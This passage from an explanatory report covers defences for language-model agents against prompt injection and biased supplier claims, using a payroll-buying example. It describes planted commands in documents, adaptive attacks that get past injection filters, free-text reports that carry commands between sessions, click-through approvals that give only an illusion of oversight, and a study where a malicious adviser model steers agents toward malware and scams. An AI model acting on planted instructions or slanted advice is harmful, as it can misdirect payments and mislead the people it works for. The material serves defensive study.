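FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the planning model more choice. It hides a piece of data in a variable only if showing it would lower the trust label of the context. The model can pass the variable on without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable if neither is enough, but then the context becomes untrusted and the harness blocks the important tools.

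They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The results in the table are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are out of date as a guide to how models behave, but they still show how much the rules limit the tasks an agent can complete. The attack column counts successful attacks, and the others give the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

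| Agent | Attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, labels and checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding labels and checks to the ordinary agent stopped every attack but prevented it from completing most of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovered some of those tasks by hiding text the model didn't need to see. With a better model, o1 (a reasoning model from late 2024), FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

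The zeros show that the software enforced the rules, but not that a company would label its data correctly. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark appeared there, which a company can't do because it doesn't know where attacks will come from.

They also excluded some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successes, including ones that only changed the text of an answer. That is reasonable in a test of whether attackers can hijack an agent's actions, but it means that Supplier B could change an answer from "choose Supplier A" to "choose Supplier B" without the attack being counted as a success.

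Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the action as intended, because the software had no way to tell a real bill from a planted one.

### Agents that do less

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent while it relies on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and designing them so that untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger any harmful action. The table lists their six patterns and what a hostile document could still do under each.

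| Pattern | How it works | What a document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the agent can't use it either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a final step combines the answers | Change the answer about itself |
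| Two models | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Change the values that pass through |
| Code, then execute | The model writes the plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless a policy checks them |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text from the context once the agent has used it | Influence the step at which the agent reads it |

The paper works through ten examples but includes no experiments, so it supports its patterns with arguments rather than success rates. Map-reduce suits the payroll agent best. A separate copy of a model would read and score each of the three suppliers' proposals. An instruction on Supplier B's page to ignore Supplier A would then have no effect on Supplier A's score, because the copy reading that page would score only Supplier B.

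Supplier B could still raise its own score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this in their résumé example because an applicant could also move up the ranking with a particularly good-looking résumé. They accept it too readily, because an honest applicant needs experience to write a good résumé, whereas a planted command might get the same score for someone without it. Isolation does stop a cheat from lowering honest applicants' scores, though the cheat can still take a place from one of them.

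### Attackers who adapt

FIDES was tested against a fixed set of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with attacks that adapted to each defence, across ten defences and five models. Filters that look for planted instructions did much worse than the fixed tests had suggested. With GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, a filter called PIGuard let through none of the fixed attacks but 28.0% of the adaptive ones.

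Systems that restrict an agent's actions gave better protection. CaMeL protected agents the most overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion more than any other defence. DRIFT, which limits an agent to a plan based on the user's request, let through 1.5% of adaptive attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. Two other systems, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Most of the researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

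An attack was also more likely to succeed when the user left more to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups, which in the payroll case would look like this:

- The manager names the action and all its details: "Pay £500 to Supplier A's account on our list."
- The manager names the action, but the details are in a document: "Pay Supplier A's invoice."
- The manager leaves the action itself to a document: "Do whatever Supplier C's guide says."

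With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases in the last group, against 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two. A plausible explanation is that when the user has asked the agent to do what a document says, a planted instruction doesn't need to stand out from the rest of it, though the tasks may have differed in other ways too. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate to 11% or less in every group, partly by refusing most actions that such open requests might lead to.

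More exact instructions therefore reduce the risk, but few people will keep writing out every step for an agent that is meant to save them work.

### The Rule of Two

Deployers without the time to build something like CaMeL can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
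- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a single session. If a job needs all three, the agent should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to agents that can move money.

The payroll agent has all three properties, and the IT department could remove any one of them. Without A, the agent could read text only from trusted senders, so it couldn't compare new suppliers. Without B, it could browse suppliers' websites freely but couldn't look up what the company spends now or use the payment system. Without C, it could read everything and write a recommendation, but the manager would have to make the payment.

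Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session if the change blocks the attacker's route. The payroll agent could research suppliers on the web without access to company data, then lose its outside connections before it opened the company's accounts. The IT department would have to be careful if it split the job into two sessions instead. If the first session writes a free-text report and the second reads it with the payment tool connected, the report can carry a planted command into the second session. That session would appear safe because it never opened a supplier's document.

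The rule limits only the worst outcomes. Meta acknowledges that it doesn't cover less serious ones, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. A recommendation slanted towards Supplier B is one of these less serious outcomes.

### Asking a person

CaMeL, FIDES and the Rule of Two all rely on human approval for actions their rules don't allow automatically. Coding assistants already ask for this kind of approval. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat reads files without asking in one popular code editor but asks before taking other actions.

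Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, measured how many of these requests labels could save. They used AgentDojo and counted the tasks an agent completed with no more than *k* approvals:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model the rules so it can avoid breaking them. The table gives their results for o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

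| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent, asks only when labels require it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With unlimited approvals, the first three agents completed about the same share of tasks. This result changes how much labels seem to limit an agent, because earlier tests had compared a labelled agent that could never ask for help with an ordinary agent that never had to. For a company whose agent already asks before every payment, labels would reduce interruptions without reducing the number of finished jobs.

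Prudentia can also ask a person to *endorse* a document, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, including an eleventh task that the person overlooked. Separate approvals would have given them another chance to notice the extra task.

All this assumes that people catch bad requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would stop an attack. They didn't test this on anyone, and Meta doesn't report how often people catch bad requests either. The evidence is mostly indirect. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on the habit of approving everything, which they call confirmation fatigue. Willison predicted this habit for AI assistants in 2023, and in 2025 he gave the example of Troy Hunt, a security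 researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Attention lapses because bad requests are rare. If the finance manager gets 50 requests a week and one a year is bad (these figures are invented), one request in 2,600 is bad. A manager who approved everything unread would be right 99.96% of the time, and would probably come to see reading the requests as a waste of time.

Even an attentive manager who is asked "Approve payment of £500 to Supplier A?" can't tell whether the account belongs to the supplier. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the prompt should show labels and where the data came from, for example that the account number comes from a PDF and isn't on the approved list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a careful person could still miss some attacks, such as private data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

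The Frontier Model Forum worries that approval prompts people click through may create only an "illusion of oversight". A company could test its own prompts by occasionally inserting a harmless fake, such as a payment to an account that its finance department controls, and counting how many people approve. Companies already test their staff this way with fake phishing emails.

### When the choice depends on what suppliers wrote

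The restrictions work best when the user's request specifies what the agent should do. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on a benchmark where an agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, because nothing the agent had to do depended on what other users had written.

Choosing a supplier is different, because the suppliers' text has to influence the decision. A strict rule that untrusted data must not influence a consequential action would therefore prevent the agent from doing the job. The IT department can relax the rule and let the agent act on its comparison, but then any slant in the documents can affect the action too. No labelling scheme prevents this, because the accurate price and the misleading comparison come from the same page and carry the same label.

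The department could instead let the agent recommend a supplier and leave the purchase to the manager, so that the agent can't spend money itself. But FIDES, for example, treats an answer to the user as harmless by default, so it wouldn't check the recommendation. If the manager accepts it without question, Supplier B gets the sale even though the agent never used a restricted tool.

*Narrow extraction* is a partial solution. Before anyone opens the documents, the privileged model or the manager writes a form with fields such as the monthly price per employee, the contract's end date, and whether the software files Irish payroll taxes. A quarantined model fills in one form for each supplier, and ordinary software checks that each entry is a number, a date, or a yes or no. The agent then compares the forms.

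A form protects the agent because it can carry very little information. An answer with *n* possible values holds at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no holds at most one bit, and a price between £1 and £20, to the nearest penny, holds about 11. A written command to forward a rival's quote needs far more than that, so it can't get through, and neither can praise, insults about rivals or appeals to urgency. Costa and colleagues include the type of value in the labels they attach to untrusted answers, so a deployer can let a yes or no influence an action but prevent a paragraph from doing so. They left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because most of its tasks didn't need it, so the test doesn't show how well it works.

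A few bits are still enough to decide a purchase. Choosing among three suppliers takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If Supplier B falsely claims to file Irish taxes, the form will contain a valid "yes", and that one bit may win the supplier the contract. Software can check that an answer is a yes or a no, but that check doesn't show whether the answer is true. The quarantined model can also enter the wrong value, by mistake or because it followed planted instructions.

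Omissions from the form matter too. Suppose Supplier A charges £7 per employee per month, and Supplier B charges £6 plus a £1,500 set-up fee that it mentions near the end of its page. For 80 people, a form with only a monthly price makes Supplier B look cheaper over the first year, at £5,760 against £6,720. With the fee, Supplier B costs £7,260. Every entry on the form is true, but Supplier B wins because nobody thought to include set-up fees. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a user who doesn't know a product well may miss relevant categories, and suggest asking a model to propose some. The model should do this before it sees any supplier's page, or Supplier B could influence the categories too.

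Some of what a buyer needs to know doesn't fit on a form, such as whether a supplier's support staff are any good. A yes-or-no entry for "good support" would only record each supplier's opinion of itself. The form is still better than a free-text summary, because the manager can check five entries against each proposal in a few minutes and have the important ones written into the contract.

### Who has to do what

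No single company controls all of these measures. The model's developer can't know which accounts the payroll company has approved, and the IT department can't retrain the model. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 divides the work among five groups. The last column of the table applies that division to the payroll company.

| Group | Role in the brief | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
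| Developers | Anticipate how people will deploy their models, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and corrupted memory | Train the model to resist commands in proposals |
| Deployers | Isolate the agent, limit its access, check inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs | Maintain the approved list, the spending limit and the labels |
| Tool and harness providers | Supply parts that developers and deployers build into agents | Offer a payment tool that can require a trusted payee |
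| Third parties, such as merchants and websites | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do | The bank questions a payment outside the agent's limits |
| Users | Decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant or withdraw | The manager disconnects the mailbox when the agent doesn't need it |

Deployers have the most to do, because they choose the data and tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, since a valid credential doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised. For example, a working login to the payment system doesn't establish what the agent may pay for.

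Some of the simpler controls are already in products. The Forum describes agents that can browse while logged out of the user's accounts, one-time permissions for sensitive information, and systems that stop an agent from automatically opening web addresses that aren't publicly indexed. The last control would block many attempts to smuggle data out in a web address. The Forum also describes CaMeL but doesn't name a product that uses it.

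The Forum suggests granting a permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it straight afterwards. That would suit the payroll agent, which needs the payment tool for a minute or two at the end of a comparison that might take hours. It would work less well for a recurring job such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, because someone would have to keep renewing the permission.

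The division includes merchants such as Supplier B among the third parties that might help keep an agent within its authority, but it leaves a gap by giving them no duty about what they write for agents to read. Developers and deployers can keep a supplier's text away from the payment system, but only the supplier can ensure that the text is honest.

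## Weighing claims from sources with an interest in the decision

Even if Supplier B's page contains no commands and nothing hidden, the agent still has to decide how much to trust the supplier's claim that the software files Irish payroll taxes.

Psychologists call this skill *vigilance*, which means deciding how much to believe a message based on its sender's reliability and motives. A vigilant reader doesn't reject everything a supplier writes, since the supplier usually knows its product best.

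### How much a claim should change a belief

Suppose that before reading the page, the agent puts the probability that the software files Irish taxes at 0.30 (the figures here are invented). A supplier whose software files them will advertise this 98% of the time. A supplier whose software doesn't will make the same claim 90% of the time, perhaps because it plans to add the feature or counts a manual workaround. Bayes' rule gives the probability after reading the claim:

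$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{0.98 \times 0.30}{0.98 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.70} \approx 0.32$$

The claim has taught the agent almost nothing. Now suppose that an auditor has tested the software. The auditor reports that it files Irish taxes 95% of the time when it does and 5% of the time when it doesn't:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} \approx 0.89$$

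The auditor is slightly less likely than the supplier to make the statement when it's true, but the auditor's report is stronger evidence because the auditor rarely makes the statement when it's false. The *likelihood ratio* is the rate at which a source makes the statement when it's true, divided by the rate at which it does so when it's false. This ratio is 1.09 for the supplier and 19 for the auditor. More confident wording doesn't change the supplier's ratio if any supplier could write the same words.

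With these figures, the agent would learn more if Supplier B didn't mention Irish taxes. Only 2% of suppliers with the feature would leave it out, compared with 10% of those without it, so the probability that Supplier B has the feature would fall from 0.30 to 0.08.

The 90% is the hardest number to estimate, because buyers seldom know how often sellers make a claim falsely. They can at least ask what a seller would lose by making a false claim. If suppliers had to pay any fines their customers received for missing Irish filings, perhaps only 10% of those without the feature would claim to have it. The same sentence on Supplier B's page would then raise the probability to 0.81.

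### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender advising a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth.

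Suppose the payroll company needs staff training but doesn't know how many hours. Supplier B knows, and any figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The company wants to buy exactly what it needs, and Supplier B wants it to buy 10 hours more. If the company believed exact figures, Supplier B would add 10 to each. The company would learn to subtract 10, Supplier B would start adding 20, and the figures would soon be useless to the company.

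A vaguer message can still be reliable. Supplier B describes the need as "light" if it is below 30 hours and "heavy" if it is above, and the company buys the middle of the range, 15 hours or 65. If the true need is exactly 30 hours, Supplier B would like to sell 40, which is 25 hours from either option, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the need is lower, it prefers the company to hear "light", and if the need is higher, it prefers "heavy". If Supplier B wanted to sell 25 or more extra hours, even this message would be unreliable.

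According to a lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when the receiver wants the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing from the messages when their interests are directly opposed.

Choosing a supplier is close to the worst case, because Supplier B wants the contract whether or not its software suits the company. If the phrase "trusted partner" made agents more likely to buy, every supplier would use it, and it would no longer help agents tell suppliers apart. Agents should therefore give superlatives almost no weight, although they swayed the small models in *Advertising to Agents*.

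Supplier B can still be a good source on some questions. If it earns about the same from two of its plans, it has little reason to mislead the company about which one suits 80 people. The agent can also believe Supplier B if it says its software doesn't file Irish taxes, since a supplier with that feature would be unlikely to deny having it.

### Claims that a buyer can check

Two economists separately showed that when a seller can withhold facts but can't lie about them, buyers should assume the worst about whatever he withholds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. If he says only that the box contains at least six, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches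 the same result and concludes that the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

Suppose that payroll suppliers make errors on 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% of payslips, and that each rate is equally common. If buyers assumed that any supplier that didn't publish its rate was average, at 3%, then suppliers with rates of 1% and 2% would publish theirs. The remaining suppliers would average 4%, so those at 3% would publish too. Those at 4% would follow, and only those at 5% would have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

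It depends on several assumptions, which the table tests on the payroll example.

| Assumption | In the payroll case |
|---|---|
| The seller can't profit from a lie | Plausible for a price written into the contract, but not for "excellent support" |
| The buyer knows that the seller has the information | Supplier B knows whether it files Irish taxes, but may never have measured its error rate |
| Disclosure is cheap | Publishing a set-up fee costs nothing, but an audit could cost a small supplier more than the contract is worth |
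| The buyer notices what is missing | Only if the form has a field for it |
| The buyer can take in everything | A manager who reads summaries can't |

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the older research on the second and third assumptions. If disclosure is costly, sellers below some level of quality stay silent. If the seller might not have the information, buyers can't tell concealment from ignorance. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), however, a disclosure cost prevents unravelling only if some sellers would be worse off paying to disclose than admitting the worst for free.

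The finance manager can make some of these assumptions true. If the company asks all three suppliers for their set-up fees and error rates, no supplier can claim it didn't know the buyer was interested. The form should distinguish "no" from "not answered", and the agent should treat an unanswered fee question as a warning.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose Supplier B has 20 customers and publishes glowing references from three. If each customer had a 50% chance of being delighted, the supplier could almost certainly find three who were. If the chance were only 20%, it could still find three 79% of the time. The likelihood ratio between these two cases is about 1.3, so the references are weak evidence even if every word is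 genuine.

Some qualities are too difficult to describe or verify. Grossman gives the example of how a car is built, and proposes a warranty on something the buyer can observe, such as a breakdown. A seller of bad cars would lose money on that warranty. The payroll company can't easily judge a supplier's support staff, but it could ask the supplier to promise a refund whenever a payslip error goes uncorrected for more than two days. If the supplier refuses, the company has learned more than it did from the supplier's page.

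### Whether models discount interested claims

An agent could be told all of this and still believe a sales pitch. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on how models respond to motives. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are dated.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture. They then learned another player's answer, either as advice or by secretly seeing it. They moved their estimates further towards an answer they had secretly seen, which the other player had no chance to distort, than towards advice. They also gave the other player's answer less weight when they were competing with that player.

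In the second, models judged products recommended by 16 speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned from the recommendation. The researchers compared the judgments with a rational model in which a speaker cares about

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_L + (1 - \lambda) R_S$$

where *R*<sub>L</sub> is the listener's reward, *R*<sub>S</sub> is the speaker's own, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. A rational listener trusts a speaker less when λ is low and the speaker's own reward is high. The judgments of four large models, including GPT-4o, correlated with the rational model at 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

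Models trained to reason at length did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.793 when it judged advice given to itself but −0.141 when it judged advice given to a user, and an agent usually works for a user.

The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Three models rated each product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Their product ratings barely correlated with the rational model's predictions from the other two ratings (−0.01 to 0.19). Adding a sentence that instructed the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the range to between 0.03 and 0.31. Most results were also worse on the longest quarter of the transcripts than on the shortest, which suggests that an agent may do worse with long documents such as a 40-page proposal.

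Wu and colleagues measured whether each model's ratings were consistent with one another. They had no independent measure of the products' quality, so the low correlations don't prove that the models accepted the adverts' claims. Every channel in the sample was paid to promote something, and if the models detected little difference between the channels' motives, that would partly explain the weak correlations.

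In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had models play applicants, insurance claimants and used-car sellers. Each sender mixed checkable and uncheckable claims, and a second model had a limited budget for checking them. The rules excluded prompt injection, so a sender could mislead only through its choice of claims. Models that were good at persuading were often poor at judging claims. Senders also shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on what the other model could verify. A buyer who starts checking prices should therefore expect sellers to mislead more in the parts of a proposal that nobody checks.

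### Bad advice that models can recognise

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents resist an adviser who wants them to fail. In the October 2026 revision, six models did three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that included real malware (4 tasks), picking the best of four online listings, one of them a scam (10 tasks), and choosing which of four code changes fixed a security flaw (10 tasks). The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

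The adviser was GPT-5, which had the right answer and wrote a new message at every step. It was told either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice. Without advice, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time on average. Malicious advice lowered that rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the action the adviser recommended, from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (best possible). The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could recognise bad advice but didn't evaluate it because they trusted the adviser too readily. That's reasonable, though asking for a rating may itself make a model more careful. Claude Opus 4.8, however, gave malicious advice an average of only −0.17, so it probably approved of some of it.

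Their correction, which they call a vigilance harness, makes three separate calls to the model:

1. One call reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice, which gives *v*.
3. A third chooses an action for the agent, also without seeing the advice.

Ordinary software turns the rating into an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ. (This λ is a running estimate, updated at each step.) It starts at 0.5. For a task with a single decision, their formulas reduce to

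$$\lambda = 0.5 + 0.25 \, v \, |v|$$

If the adviser's choice differs from the agent's own, the software follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds unaided. For example, if an agent that is right 68% of the time on its own rates a piece of advice at 0.645, the average for helpful advice on listings, λ is 0.60 and the software ignores the advice. Even a perfect rating raises λ only to 0.75, so in such a task the software would never override a model that succeeds more than 75% of the time alone.

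The table shows average success rates. The last column assumes that half of the advice is malicious.

| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Warning in the prompt that advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| No adviser at all | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The harness raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 points, twice as much as the warning did. But it also lowered success under helpful advice by 17.2 points, and on average agents using it did no better than an agent with no adviser. Most of its protection seems to come from ignoring advisers. A lower threshold might work better in some settings. With the threshold τ fixed at 0.5, agents choosing among listings succeeded 58% of the time under malicious advice and 93% under helpful advice, compared with 67% and 72% at the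 harness's usual setting. But in web navigation, the lower threshold did worse under both kinds of advice.

The figures for individual models are rough because there were so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest fall in the study, from 75% to zero in web navigation, but that result is based on only four tasks. In an additional test on ten Sokoban puzzles, the simple warning protected agents better than the harness did, because the models were worse at recognising bad moves.

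The results also concern an adviser rather than a supplier. The harness can set the adviser's message aside and still read the listings, but the payroll agent would have little left to judge if it set aside everything the suppliers wrote. A supplier also differs from an adviser whose only goal is to make the agent fail, because Supplier B's software may really be the best choice. So the 40.6-point drop doesn't predict the effect of a slanted proposal.

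### The cost of distrusting honest sources

In the figures above, an agent that believed everything would do better than the harness if more than about two-thirds of the advice it received were helpful. This comparison counts every failure equally, but a buyer might accept many slightly worse deals to avoid one scam.

*Four Bridges* (2026) found signs of the same drawback in a game in which one agent knew which room was deadly and could warn three others. In the 79 runs where that agent was honest, 44% of the agents that expressed scepticism entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the rates were 75% and 10%. This is an association, so the scepticism may not have caused the deaths, but it suggests that a general instruction to be suspicious is a poor substitute for a way to find out who is right.

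Mahmud and colleagues include a measure of this error, which they call paranoia. It counts the true claims that a model rejects, weighted by importance. A company could test its own agent the same way by giving it proposals whose claims the company has already checked, then counting both the true claims it rejects and the false ones it accepts.

### Recording who wrote each claim

An agent can discount a claim only if it knows who made it. A summary that reads "Supplier B files Irish taxes and has excellent support" doesn't show where those claims came from. If the summary adds "according to Supplier B", a manager at least knows that the claims come from the supplier and may be biased. The agent should record each claim with its author, the author's interest in the decision and the place where the agent found it.

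The harness should fill in the source from the web address or email account, because an author can type any name into a document. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, products and places, and attributed them to invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Because the sources were invented, the models were responding to the label alone. If Supplier B could give its own page an official-sounding name, the label would make the agent easier to mislead.

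Even an accurate record of a document's source leaves out some interests. A web address may identify a review site but not who pays it. A site that earns a commission on each sale also has an interest in the decision, so a careful agent would check whether it discloses commissions before relying on its ranking.

### Sources that don't share the interest

An outside source helps most if it would lose something by being wrong and gains nothing from the sale. An Irish company that already uses Supplier B's software fits that description better than a trade site that sells advertising.

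A few independent reports can make a claim much more probable. Suppose a trade site reports a feature 80% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. One report raises the probability that Supplier B files Irish taxes from 0.30 to 0.63. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, which raises the probability to 0.96. But if all three sites copied Supplier B's press release, their reports add no evidence beyond Supplier B's own claim, and the probability is still 0.32.

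Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could make a model favor that source over a more credible one. Extra training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, so newer models may behave differently.

An agent can identify some copies by looking for shared wording and errors, use the dates to find the earliest version, and count everything that comes from it as one source. Paraphrases are harder to detect, especially now that a supplier can have a model quickly write 20 versions of its press release.

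A planted source is worse than a copy because it appears to be independent. Suppose there's a 20% chance that the auditor in the earlier example works for Supplier B and makes false claims as often as Supplier B would. The auditor's report then raises the probability to only 0.65, instead of 0.89. A small doubt about a source's independence removes much of its value as corroboration, so the agent should look up the auditor on its own, for instance in a professional register, rather than follow a link from Supplier B's page.

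Relying on corroboration also favours suppliers that people already write about. A new company with good software may have no audits and few customers. If the agent counts this against the company, it will keep choosing established suppliers, much as the models in Chu and Hou's skincare test always chose the known brand until a rival invented evidence. The new company can also make its claims credible with a checkable offer.

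### Asking for facts that someone can check

The agent can ask Supplier B to back up its claim of "full Irish support" with a test it could fail, such as producing a sample filing for a fictional employee or providing a trial account in which the company can run last month's payroll. An honest supplier can usually do this easily. The company should choose the fictional employee itself, since the supplier would naturally pick a case that works.

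Checks take time, so the agent should start with claims that could change the decision. If Supplier B would lose on price even with the Irish feature, the agent has no reason to test it. If the feature would decide the contract and the probability is near 0.32, testing it is more useful than reading another ten pages. If no one can test a claim before buying, the contract should include it so that the supplier loses money if the claim is false.

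### Leaving one source out

The agent can also repeat its comparison with a source removed and see whether the answer changes. The influence of a source *s* on the choice of Supplier B is

$$I(s) = P(\text{B} \mid \text{all sources}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{all sources except } s)$$

Suppose the agent recommends Supplier B in 70 of 100 runs when it sees every source it found, but in only 30 of 100 when it sees all of them except one comparison site. The finance manager then knows the recommendation depends largely on that site and can find out who owns it. The result doesn't prove manipulation, because a good audit could justifiably have just as much influence.

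To test whether the prose on Supplier B's page affects the agent's recommendation, the manager can remove it and keep the entries on the form. Removing the entire page would be less useful, since the agent can hardly recommend a supplier it knows nothing about. If the agent recommends Supplier B only when it reads the prose, the adjectives or the comparison with Supplier A may have swayed it, or the prose may contain a relevant fact that the form left out. The manager can then read the page to judge which explanation is more likely.

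This method can fail when several sources repeat the same false claim, because removing any one of them may change nothing and each will appear harmless. The agent therefore has to remove all sources with a common origin together, which it can do only if it has recorded where each claim came from. Repeated runs also cost money. With 12 sources and 100 runs for each version, the agent would have to make the comparison 1,300 times, so a company buying one payroll system might settle for a few runs on the two or three sources that seem to matter most.
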